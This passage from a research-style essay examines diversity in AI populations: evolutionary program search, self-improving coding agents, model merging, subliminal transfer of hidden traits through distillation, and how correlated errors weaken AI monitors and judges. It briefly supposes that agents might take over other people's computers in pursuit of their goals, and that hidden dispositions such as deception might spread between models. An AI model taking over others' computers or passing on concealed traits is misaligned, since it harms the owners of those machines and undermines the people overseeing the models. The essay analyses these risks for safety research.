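3. Run the offspring to get its score and to find the cell that matches its behaviour.
4. Put the offspring in that cell if the cell is empty or if the offspring outscores the occupant. Otherwise, discard it.

Suppose the grid has six cells and starts with these scores:

| | Little memory | Some memory | Much memory |
|---|---|---|---|
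| Few threads | 20 | 35 | empty |
| Many threads | 60 | empty | 40 |

The first offspring starts few threads, covers much memory and scores 15. It enters, because its cell is empty. The second starts many threads, covers much memory and scores 50, so it replaces the 40. The third scores 55, but it belongs in the cell with the 60, so the algorithm discards it:

| | Little memory | Some memory | Much memory |
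|---|---|---|---|
| Few threads | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Many threads | 60 | empty | 50 |

The algorithm has kept a program that scores 15 and thrown away one that scores 55. It is designed to do this because a small change to the weak program may lead to programs that no descendant of the strong one would reach. When Kumar and colleagues put all programs in a single cell, so that only the best survived, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

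MAP-Elites preserves diversity only along the axes its designer chose for the grid. Programs that differ only in other ways compete for the same cell, and all but one are discarded. The number of cells is also fixed, so the algorithm can slow a population's collapse into one type but cannot create new kinds of niche.

### Evolving the problems too

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, addresses the shortage of problems by evolving them. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers, each paired with its own obstacle course. While the walkers train on their courses, the algorithm occasionally makes slightly altered copies of the courses. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and favors those unlike the courses it already has. It also tests walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's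 current walker if another does better there.

These transfers matter most. Hughes and colleagues report that POET's walkers eventually solve courses they could not learn through direct training, because they pick up part of the necessary skill on other courses. The digital soup of Cicala's group similarly depended on links between niches. POET preserves a diversity of tasks, and the walkers become diverse as a result because each specializes in its own terrain.

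POET still stalls in the end. Its courses vary in only a few respects, such as the width of a gap, and Hughes and colleagues expect novelty to stop once the walkers can cross every possible terrain. Evolving the tasks only delays this point, because the designers have fixed the range of possible tasks. Packard and colleagues distinguish between optimising within a space of possibilities and expanding the space itself, and POET mostly does the first.

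### Language models as a source of variation

Language models can propose changes that make sense, which makes it practical to evolve programs in ordinary programming languages. The best-known system that does this is AlphaEvolve. It keeps a population of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The system is limited to problems where a computer can check candidate solutions automatically (Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). According to a later Google DeepMind post, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), algorithms it optimised now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

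Google has disclosed little about how AlphaEvolve maintains diversity. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the developers mention MAP-Elites and "islands", which are separate subpopulations, without giving details. OpenEvolve, an open-source system, gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes a similar set-up for evolving search-engine algorithms, in which the best programs on each island periodically migrate to neighbouring ones. Its grid sorts programs by the length of their code and by how much their text differs from that of other programs. Neither measure captures behaviour, so a full grid could still contain many programs that do the same thing.

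AlphaEvolve works on whatever problem the user supplies, so its evolution has no further goal once it solves that problem. It fits what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call the breeder scenario.

The language model may also narrow the search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models alter a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so selection played no part. They treated programs as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as whether they turned left or right. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared, so 300 changes produced about 20 structures at most. The rate of convergence varied with the prompt and model, but the tendency remained. A conventional method that inserts random code did not converge to a comparable degree. The programs were tiny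 and written in a language made for the experiment, so the figures may not carry over to large software. Still, the result suggests that a model's biases can reduce a population's variety before any competition starts.

One possible remedy is to use several models. *DEI* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve pairs a larger and a smaller model from the same family, and proposes mixing families to get more varied suggestions. But more variety is not always better. *LEVI* (2026) measures the spread of an archive as the average distance between its programs in a numerical representation of the code. On two scheduling problems, the archive with the widest spread was filled with low-scoring programs. The full method had a narrower spread but a better mix of variety and quality.

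### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve's programs, those in the Darwin Gödel Machine improve the system that alters them. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, made of ordinary program code around a language model that stays fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has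 some chance.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks from a second benchmark, Polyglot. On the whole of Polyglot it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
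| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system hardly improved on SWE-bench and did not improve on Polyglot at all. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the version without an archive always continues from its latest working agent, even when that agent is worse than its parent, and so loses good designs as well as variety. Always branching from the best agent is a fairer comparison, because the system can still return to earlier successes. On SWE-bench, that version gains about 17 points over having no archive, and letting weaker agents reproduce too adds about 10 more. Only the second gain can be credited to diversity. It is probably real, since three runs of the complete system on Polyglot differed by only a few points. The best SWE-bench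 agent also had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

All the agents descend from one ancestor and use the same language model for any given job, so their diversity is fairly shallow. A flaw in that model would affect every agent in the archive.

Later work keeps the archive and changes other parts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides evolution with a measure taken over a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can then be a good parent if its descendants do well. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which had been fixed. Over five runs of each version, the median score for predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 0.71 with the archive and stayed at 0 without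 it. The runs without an archive varied widely, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.56. The starting agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded improvement, since the tasks and the language models stayed fixed.

### An arms race that converged

In all these systems except POET, the problems stay the same while the agents improve. Competition might remove this limit, because every improvement in one competitor creates a new problem for the others. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. If it works among AI systems, an ecosystem could generate its own challenges indefinitely, as Ridley's picture of competing species seems to require.

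Kumar and colleagues tested the idea in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a memory of typically 8,000 cells and can overwrite each other's code. A warrior dies when the simulator tries to execute an invalid instruction, so warriors scatter such instructions around the memory, copy themselves or search for enemies. In the first round, the researchers used a language model and MAP-Elites to evolve a warrior that could beat a starting opponent. In each later round, they evolved a new warrior to beat that opponent and all the previous champions.

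The researchers began with a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96% of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. This figure is high because the search had trained a separate specialist against each opponent. A typical evolved warrior could beat or draw with only 28% of the human warriors.

They then ran many rounds from 96 different starting warriors. The champions became better all-rounders, beating or drawing with more of the human-written warriors they had never met. Champions from independent runs also became more alike in how they fared against those warriors, though their code stayed as varied as before. The arms race therefore favoured one general way of fighting, which many different programs could carry out. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

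The convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics over many runs. If the trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The design may also have encouraged convergence, because earlier champions never adapt and each new warrior must face all of them at once, which rewards all-round ability. When warriors faced up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest one, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fell by 77%. Such cycles are one way for different strategies to coexist. A population in which many warriors adapt at the same time might stay more varied, and Kumar and colleagues suggest trying this.

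Still, the result counts against the idea that competition maintains diversity by itself. Competition here narrowed the range of what the programs did, and in the experiment by Gurkan's group, which had no competition, the language model narrowed the range of how programs were built. An AI ecosystem that relies on language models for its variation could lose diversity in both ways at once.

### Many specialists or one generalist

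Researchers in this field disagree about what the diversity is for. Artificial life researchers value a growing variety of creatures for its own sake. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette want a varied and growing supply of challenges to train what they call an increasingly general intelligence. Their example is a digital assistant that keeps seeking out new tasks and so becomes able to do almost anything people do on a computer. They define one system as more general than another if it performs acceptably on more tasks and does at least as well on every task the other performs acceptably.

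They argue that an agent that remembers its past solutions and keeps finding challenges at the edge of its ability will eventually overtake any agent that does not. This depends heavily on memory, and a network of limited size may lose old skills as it learns new ones. AdA levelled off partly because of the size of its network. Their definition also allows for specialists, since a system that performs acceptably on 95 out of 100 tasks does not count as more general than one that can do only one of those tasks but does it better.

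The experiments give some support to both specialists and generalists. POET's specialists crossed terrain that direct training could not master, and the Core War specialists as a group covered far more opponents than any one of them. But a group of specialists is useful only if someone knows which one to use for each task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents evolved only on Python tasks were slightly better at Python but worse at other languages than agents evolved on every language, so the generalists are the better choice for work in several languages.

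The choice between releasing one agent and keeping several in use matters more for safety than for performance. A developer can evolve a diverse archive, release the best agent and delete the rest. Diversity has already helped the search by then, but everyone who uses the product depends on one system. Protection against a shared failure requires different systems to remain in use, so somebody has to keep paying for agents that score worse than the best one.

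## How AI systems pass abilities to one another

A helpful mutation in an animal arises by chance and normally spreads only to that animal's descendants. AI systems can spread improvements faster. What an agent learns during use can pass to its copies, as if a blacksmith's children were born with his muscles. A system can also acquire an ability from another that isn't its parent, which biologists call horizontal transfer. Bacteria do this by exchanging small rings of DNA called plasmids, which can spread antibiotic resistance between species.

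Developers can merge the weights of several models, train one model on another's answers, or give one agent the notes and tools that another has built up. Rana and Singh agree with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that people should treat merged models, fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) as genetic material.

### Merging weights

A merge makes one model out of several without further training. The simplest method averages their weights. A more refined method works with the changes that fine-tuning made. If θ_base stands for the weights of a base model, and θ₁ and θ₂ for those of two models fine-tuned from it, then

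τ₁ = θ₁ − θ_base and τ₂ = θ₂ − θ_base

θ_new = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

Each λ sets how much of one model's change the merged model receives. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in a model tuned for Japanese and 0.44 in one tuned for maths. With both λs at 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.52. The two changes mostly cancel, and when this happens to many important weights, the merged model loses both skills.

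People used to find good proportions by trial and error. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm instead. They merged three descendants of the small open model Mistral-7B, one good at Japanese and two good at maths. On a test of maths problems in Japanese, which required both the right number and reasoning written in Japanese, the parents scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, while the merged model scored 52.0%. A similar merge with standard settings scored only 35.2%, so the search helped. Fine-tuning one parent on the 1,069 problems used to guide the search gave 43.2% at best.

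Mixing weights like this requires models that descend from the same base. In unrelated models, the weights at a given position don't correspond, so averaging them produces nonsense. Akiba and colleagues also tried passing text through whole layers of one model and then of another, which in principle works for unrelated models too. The resulting model scored 36.4% without weight mixing and 55.2% when they combined the merged model with its Japanese parent. But these models were all related, and the method needed evolved scaling factors to adjust the signals between layers. Performance fell by more than 20% without them.

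*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), a later paper from Sakana AI, added competition and mate choice. Models that solve the same test question split a fixed reward. If the reward is one point, four models that solve the same question get a quarter of a point each, while a model that is alone in solving another question gets the whole point. A model that specialises in questions that few others solve therefore survives. The algorithm picks the first parent by its total reward, and favours a second parent that does well on the questions the first one fails.

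They used this to merge a maths model and a web-shopping model, both built on Llama 2:

| | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merged model | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The merged model had the best average of any method tested, but it lost almost half of the maths parent's score. Sending each question to the right parent would give an average of about 81.5, so merging was a poor substitute for keeping both specialists. Mate choice contributed very little here. Without it the average was 63.0, a difference well within the variation between runs.

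Competition probably mattered more. An ordinary genetic algorithm without competition averaged 60.1, and its whole archive converged on a single solution. Merging works best between models that differ, but each merge makes the population more alike, so merging uses up the diversity it depends on unless something else replenishes it.

Merging takes much less computing time than training. Each run took about a day on four high-end processors, while Akiba and colleagues estimate that training one of their parent models in Japanese took more than 10,000 processor-hours. Testing candidates takes up most of the computing time in an evolutionary search, according to *Model Merging* (2026). The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other search methods that need fewer tests.

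Merging stops working once fine-tuning moves models too far from their common base. Abrantes and colleagues suspect that models evolving together would face pressure to stay compatible, because a model that drifted too far could no longer merge with the others and would stop improving. They also imagine "species" of models that merge among themselves but not with outsiders. They have not tested either idea. If they are right about the pressure, though, a population that improves by merging would tend to select against the independence that supporters of diversity want.

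### Training on another model's output

In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the output of another (the teacher). The student receives from the teacher only its output on prompts the developer chose, not its weights.

Distillation needs much less compatibility than merging. With hard labels, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, so a developer can distil a rival's model without knowing its design. With soft labels, the student learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This gives the student much more information per word, but the developer needs access to those probabilities, and the two models must divide text into tokens in similar ways. Tang, Anand and Paulo distilled between model families using only the tokens their vocabularies shared (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

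A smaller model can learn to reason much better from a larger model's answers than from its own trial and error. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored about 73% on a hard maths competition after training on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The same base model reached 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

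### Shared notes, skills and memories

Agents can also inherit things stored outside the weights. The software around a model, often called its harness, controls what information the model sees and carries out its actions. Continual Harness, the self-refining system that Rana and Singh cite, stores four kinds of entry, according to *Prime Agent* (2026): prompt notes with instructions for behaviour, memories of facts, skills in the form of executable procedures, and specifications for subagents that take on part of a task. An entry normally belongs to one session, but the agent can ask to make it global so that later sessions can use it too. The software keeps earlier versions, so a bad edit is reversible.

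In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents that handle customer requests share a memory. They search it before starting a task and can save lessons for future agents. If one agent discovers why a certain kind of refund keeps failing, later agents could look up the reason without being retrained.

An agent can use a note or skill written by another agent if it understands the text and has the tools the skill calls on. The two agents don't need a common ancestor or similar vocabularies. Of all the channels, this one is the most like the exchange of plasmids, because a small, self-contained package can enter very different hosts and work immediately.

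Researchers have good measurements of learning within one agent or one line of agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains, for example, came entirely from inherited changes to the code around a fixed model. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), from Meta, has an agent revise its stored lessons after each task, which beat other memory methods on three benchmarks with three models. But new entries can damage abilities the agent acquired earlier, so *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) evaluates each proposed change before accepting it.

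*Prime Agent* points out that the records of an agent's work can also serve as training data for later models, so a trick that one agent wrote down may end up in the weights of its successors.

### Traits that nobody meant to copy

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher that it loved, for example, owls, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that wasn't purely numbers and trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student started as an exact copy of the teacher without the instruction. A control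 student trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction. Then they asked both students neutral questions about their favourites.

In one of the largest effects, seen in a test with the model Qwen2.5-7B, the control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher biased towards him did so in about 78%. Reading the data would not have revealed the bias, because a simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing. But students of teachers biased towards elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

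Cloud's group mostly failed to pass traits between models that had started from different random weights. It offered a mathematical explanation: when a student begins with the same weights as its teacher, any step towards imitating the teacher's numbers also tends to move it towards the teacher in other respects. Tang and colleagues tested how much the common start matters, using small Pythia models that had all trained on the same text. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control, and measured how far those students' preference rose:

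| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Models therefore transmit far more to close relatives, but they still transmit something to unrelated models. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which treats a common starting point as a requirement. Close relatives had a smaller advantage in a second family of models, OLMo, where the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models that shared neither starting weights nor training text.

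The advantage disappeared when Tang and colleagues switched to a soft-label method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30 the unrelated teacher transmitted more than a teacher built from the student's own base. This transfer is easier to explain, because the text never mentioned the animal but the teacher's probabilities still covered animal names. Excluding those names in a related test greatly reduced the transfer. All these results concern harmless preferences, mostly in very small models, so they are a weak guide to how a disposition to deceive would spread.

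Hidden traits can also survive repeated copying. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of Qwen a preference for owls and ran a chain of ten students from each. Every student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The teachers mentioned owls in all their answers to questions about animals, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues picked the teachers for two of the three chains because most of their output passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical.

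When the researchers removed the standard instructions that precede each question, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still showed a shift toward the owl-loving teachers. A safety test based only on a model's answers could miss this shift.

Common ancestry speeds up learning but also spreads defects. Developers who build a whole population on one base can merge its members freely, but a bias in one member may leak into the others through harmless-looking data. Separate bases rule out ordinary merging and reduce this leakage through text. They offer less protection against defects passed on through soft-label distillation, which developers increasingly use, and none against a faulty skill in a shared library, which any agent that reads the library can pick up. Developers who want the members of a population to fail independently have to limit what those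 members exchange, even when they have different ancestors.

### Copiers need someone to copy

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 why relying only on copying fails, even when copying is easy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies Rogers's model to people and the language models they consult. Each fact changes with probability u between one language model release and the next. People can find out the current truth, which reduces their payoff by c, or ask the language model, which avoids that reduction but risks a wrong answer. Whatever they write then becomes training data for the next language model.

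Let a correct answer be worth 1, with c = 0.3 and u = 0.05. People who find out for themselves always earn 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. People who ask earn, on average, the probability a that the model is right. If a fraction f of the training text comes from people who found out, and the rest copies the previous model perfectly, a settles at

a = (1 − u)f / (1 − (1 − u)(1 − f))

| Fresh share of text (f) | Asking earns | Finding out earns |
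|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 12.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.70 |

While most people still find things out for themselves, those who ask the model do much better, so asking spreads. As it does, the model's knowledge goes stale, and the spread stops when 12.3% of the training text is fresh. Everyone then scores 0.70, exactly what they would have scored if nobody could copy, a result known as Rogers' paradox. If models write half of the training text directly, the share of people who must find things out for themselves doubles to about 25%.

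The same reasoning should apply to a population of AI agents. Agents that run experiments or test code against the real world do the work of gathering new information, and agents that only read the shared memory benefit without doing that work. These copiers are useful, but if they displace the investigators, the population will rely on outdated information as if it were current.

People can avoid the paradox in several ways. If checking an answer takes only 0.05 off the payoff, they can ask, check, and investigate only when the answer is wrong, and Le calculates that their average payoff rises to 0.93. When investigating is harder for some people than for others, those who find it hardest gain from asking even without checking. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports a simulation in which people could learn from the world, from each other or from three AI systems, and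 directing each learner to a suitable source overcame the paradox. This is some support for having several systems, provided somebody knows which to consult. All of these results come from equations and simulated people.

Le tested how trained models' knowledge becomes outdated. He trained successive generations of a small language model on text about where 2,000 fictional people lived, with 30% fresh text in each generation. When nobody moved, models that continued from their predecessor's weights gave the correct city for 65% of people, compared with only 19% for models that restarted from the original weights. When each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, the inheriting models' accuracy fell to 28%, and they gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for the restarting models. Inheriting a predecessor's weights still improved accuracy, but by much less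 than when nobody moved.

Whether copying evolves depends partly on how capable the learners are. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) simulates foragers that must learn which mushrooms are edible but can perceive only some of each mushroom's features. Social learning helped most at moderate capacity, because the least capable foragers had little worth copying and the most capable could manage alone. In simple environments, low-capacity foragers that let others' opinions change their beliefs did worse than those that ignored them, because a wrong opinion also distorted later decisions. Imitating a wrong action caused only one mistake. The foragers are not models of AI agents, but this difference is a reason to be more careful with lessons that agents store permanently than with advice they use once.

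As capacity rose, selection also came to favor copying the majority instead of the most successful forager. If capable AI systems followed the same pattern, rare abilities would become harder to keep.

### Whether mutual training narrows a population

Rare knowledge can vanish even when nothing favors common knowledge. Le trained simple word-prediction models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each new generation on text the previous one produced. After twelve generations, only 20% of the original rare words remained. With 30% fresh text in every generation, 75% remained. The losses closely matched the standard equations for genetic drift, in which small populations lose rare gene variants by chance because each generation is a limited sample of the last.

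Filtering can make this far worse. With a pretrained language model, keeping a random half of each generation's output left 57% of the rare words after ten generations, while keeping the half to which the model assigned the highest probability left 5%. Developers routinely filter synthetic data, and a filter that favours typical text acts like a forager that copies the majority.

These experiments follow single lineages. In a population, text from one model can restore what another has lost, as migrants bring lost gene variants back to an island. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that differences between models reduce this kind of loss. But heavy migration also makes island populations more alike, and *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that models converge when they train on other models' output as well as their own. The two claims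 are compatible, because differences between models can slow the loss while they last, but mutual training gradually removes them. Cicala's group found a similar trade-off in their digital soup, where a few links between niches helped and many did harm. Nobody knows how much exchange is best for language models.

In Le's word-prediction experiments, training each generation on all the earlier text, including the original, preserved every rare word. This works for words because they rarely go out of date, but an archive of facts would also preserve facts that are no longer true, such as old addresses.

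## When diversity prevents a common failure

Supporters of an AI ecosystem want its members to differ because they expect different systems to fail at different times. Zenil's group expresses this expectation mathematically in its 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. The group claims that for independent agents with orthogonal (unrelated) objectives, the probability of all of them turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows.

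This is correct for independent agents. If each turns harmful with probability p, all n do so with probability pⁿ. But unrelated goals don't make failures independent. Developers can give two agents different goals by changing their prompts, as the group does in its experiments, but agents that run on the same model share its flaws. Very different goals can also lead to the same harmful act. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to prove a theorem might both benefit from taking over other people's computers.

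### All fail or any fail

Suppose each of ten systems has a 10% chance of a harmful failure. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten systems fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Now add a shared flaw that strikes all ten systems 5% of the time. To keep each system's total risk at 10%, its separate risk r in the remaining 95% of cases has to satisfy

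0.05 + 0.95r = 0.10

which gives r ≈ 0.053. Then

P(all fail) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053¹⁰ ≈ 5%

P(at least one fails) = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.053)¹⁰ ≈ 45%

Ten identical copies that always fail together complete the comparison:

| | All ten fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 0.00000001% | 65% |
| Systems with a shared flaw | 5% | 45% |
| Identical copies | 10% | 10% |

The shared flaw makes total failure 500 million times as likely as it is among independent systems. Adding more systems barely helps, because the probability can never fall below the 5% that comes from the flaw. But the flaw also makes it less likely that at least one system fails. In every row, one system in ten fails on average, so diversity doesn't reduce the average number of failures, but it makes them less likely to all happen at once.

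Whether diversity reduces harm depends on how many systems must fail for the harm to occur. Suppose ten AI monitors watch a bank's payments and any one of them can stop a theft. A thief succeeds only if all ten miss the theft, so making their failures independent greatly reduces the risk. But suppose ten companies each offer a model that might explain how to make a biological weapon. Someone refused by nine models can ask the tenth, and is more likely to get an answer from ten different models than from ten copies of one.

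Monitors can also raise false alarms, and a single false alarm is enough to block an honest payment. If each of the ten monitors independently blocks 10% of honest payments, together they block 65%. The bank might therefore require six of the ten to agree before it blocks a payment. If the monitors err independently, six or more are wrong at once only about 0.015% of the time, but the shared flaw raises this to 5%.

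Zenil's group also claims that diversity "ensures that no single system gains unchecked dominance". The calculation doesn't support this, because it covers only the case where every agent turns harmful. One system could dominate while the other nine remain harmless, and a population of independent systems is more likely than one of correlated systems to contain at least one that tries to dominate.

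### The corn blight of 1970

The biological case for variety rests largely on crops. In the 1960s, American seed companies bred most of their maize from plants that produced no fertile pollen, so they didn't have to remove tassels to make hybrids. The trait came from the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, and by 1970 about 85% of the country's maize had the same type of cytoplasm. That year a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread. It was especially destructive to plants with this cytoplasm, and the country lost about 15% of its maize crop.

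Farmers had been buying many hybrids with different names and different nuclear genes, but these hybrids shared the type of cytoplasm that the fungus exploited. Seed companies still had plants with ordinary cytoplasm and went back to them within about two years. Variety in the field would have helped earlier, since spores that land on resistant plants don't spread the disease.

A monoculture here is a population so alike that one flaw affects most of its members. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that the comparison with crops is common in computer security. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a quick analogy with agriculture shouldn't convince anyone that shared algorithms are bad.

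The maize analogy works for harms that require most systems to fail, since a country can lose one variety and still eat. When one failure is enough to cause harm, Brin's comparison to invasive species fits better. Most introduced species do little damage, but each additional one is another chance of an invasion, and the harmless ones don't make up for the one that spreads. Importing fewer species is therefore safer.

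### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time on average. Random choice would give 33%, because each question there has three wrong answers.

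Even unrelated models could agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The figures therefore don't show how much of the agreement comes from shared training, though the reason systems fail together hardly matters for safety.

Buying models from different companies offered little protection against shared errors. After allowing for other characteristics, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies did, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 points on the second. One pair from different companies, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

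More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because accurate models often agree because they are both right. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of the questions. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

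Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other on both sets of questions. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Part of the trend could come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the correct answer and both be marked wrong, so as models make fewer real errors, their apparent errors will look more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. The audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as having possibly wrong answer keys, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about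 5%. This suggests that bad keys have little effect on the results for small models, but they could matter more for strong models, which make few real errors.

### How many independent opinions a group is worth

A standard formula converts correlated systems into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

n is the number of systems, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair of systems, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to models that judge which of two answers is better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives correlations for forecasts of 568 events, and the last row of the table shows the formula's result for those correlations.

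| Task | Systems | ρ | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers (Hossain and colleagues) | Ten judges made from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Judging answers (Hossain and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Rough estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | Thirty estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
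| Forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites earlier research showing that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. If the comparison with AI models is fair, three people give a much broader range of opinion than three leading models.

Using judges from different companies again made little difference. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested as judges, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among the three from Google. The errors of leading models and small open ones correlated much less, at 0.07. Adding five small judges to the six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

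This didn't always produce better decisions. On the main set of questions, a vote of all eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time, while a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. On a second set, about safety, the leading models were hardly better than the small ones, and the mixed group did best, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding weaker systems for variety helps only if they aren't too much weaker.

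### When every model is wrong

The correlation between pairs also doesn't reliably predict the chance that a whole group fails. Suppose three systems each fail half the time. In one population, either none fails or exactly two do, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely. In another, either exactly one fails or all three do, again with four equally likely outcomes. In both populations, the failures of any two systems are independent. Yet the three systems never all fail together in the first population, and they do so a quarter of the time in the second.

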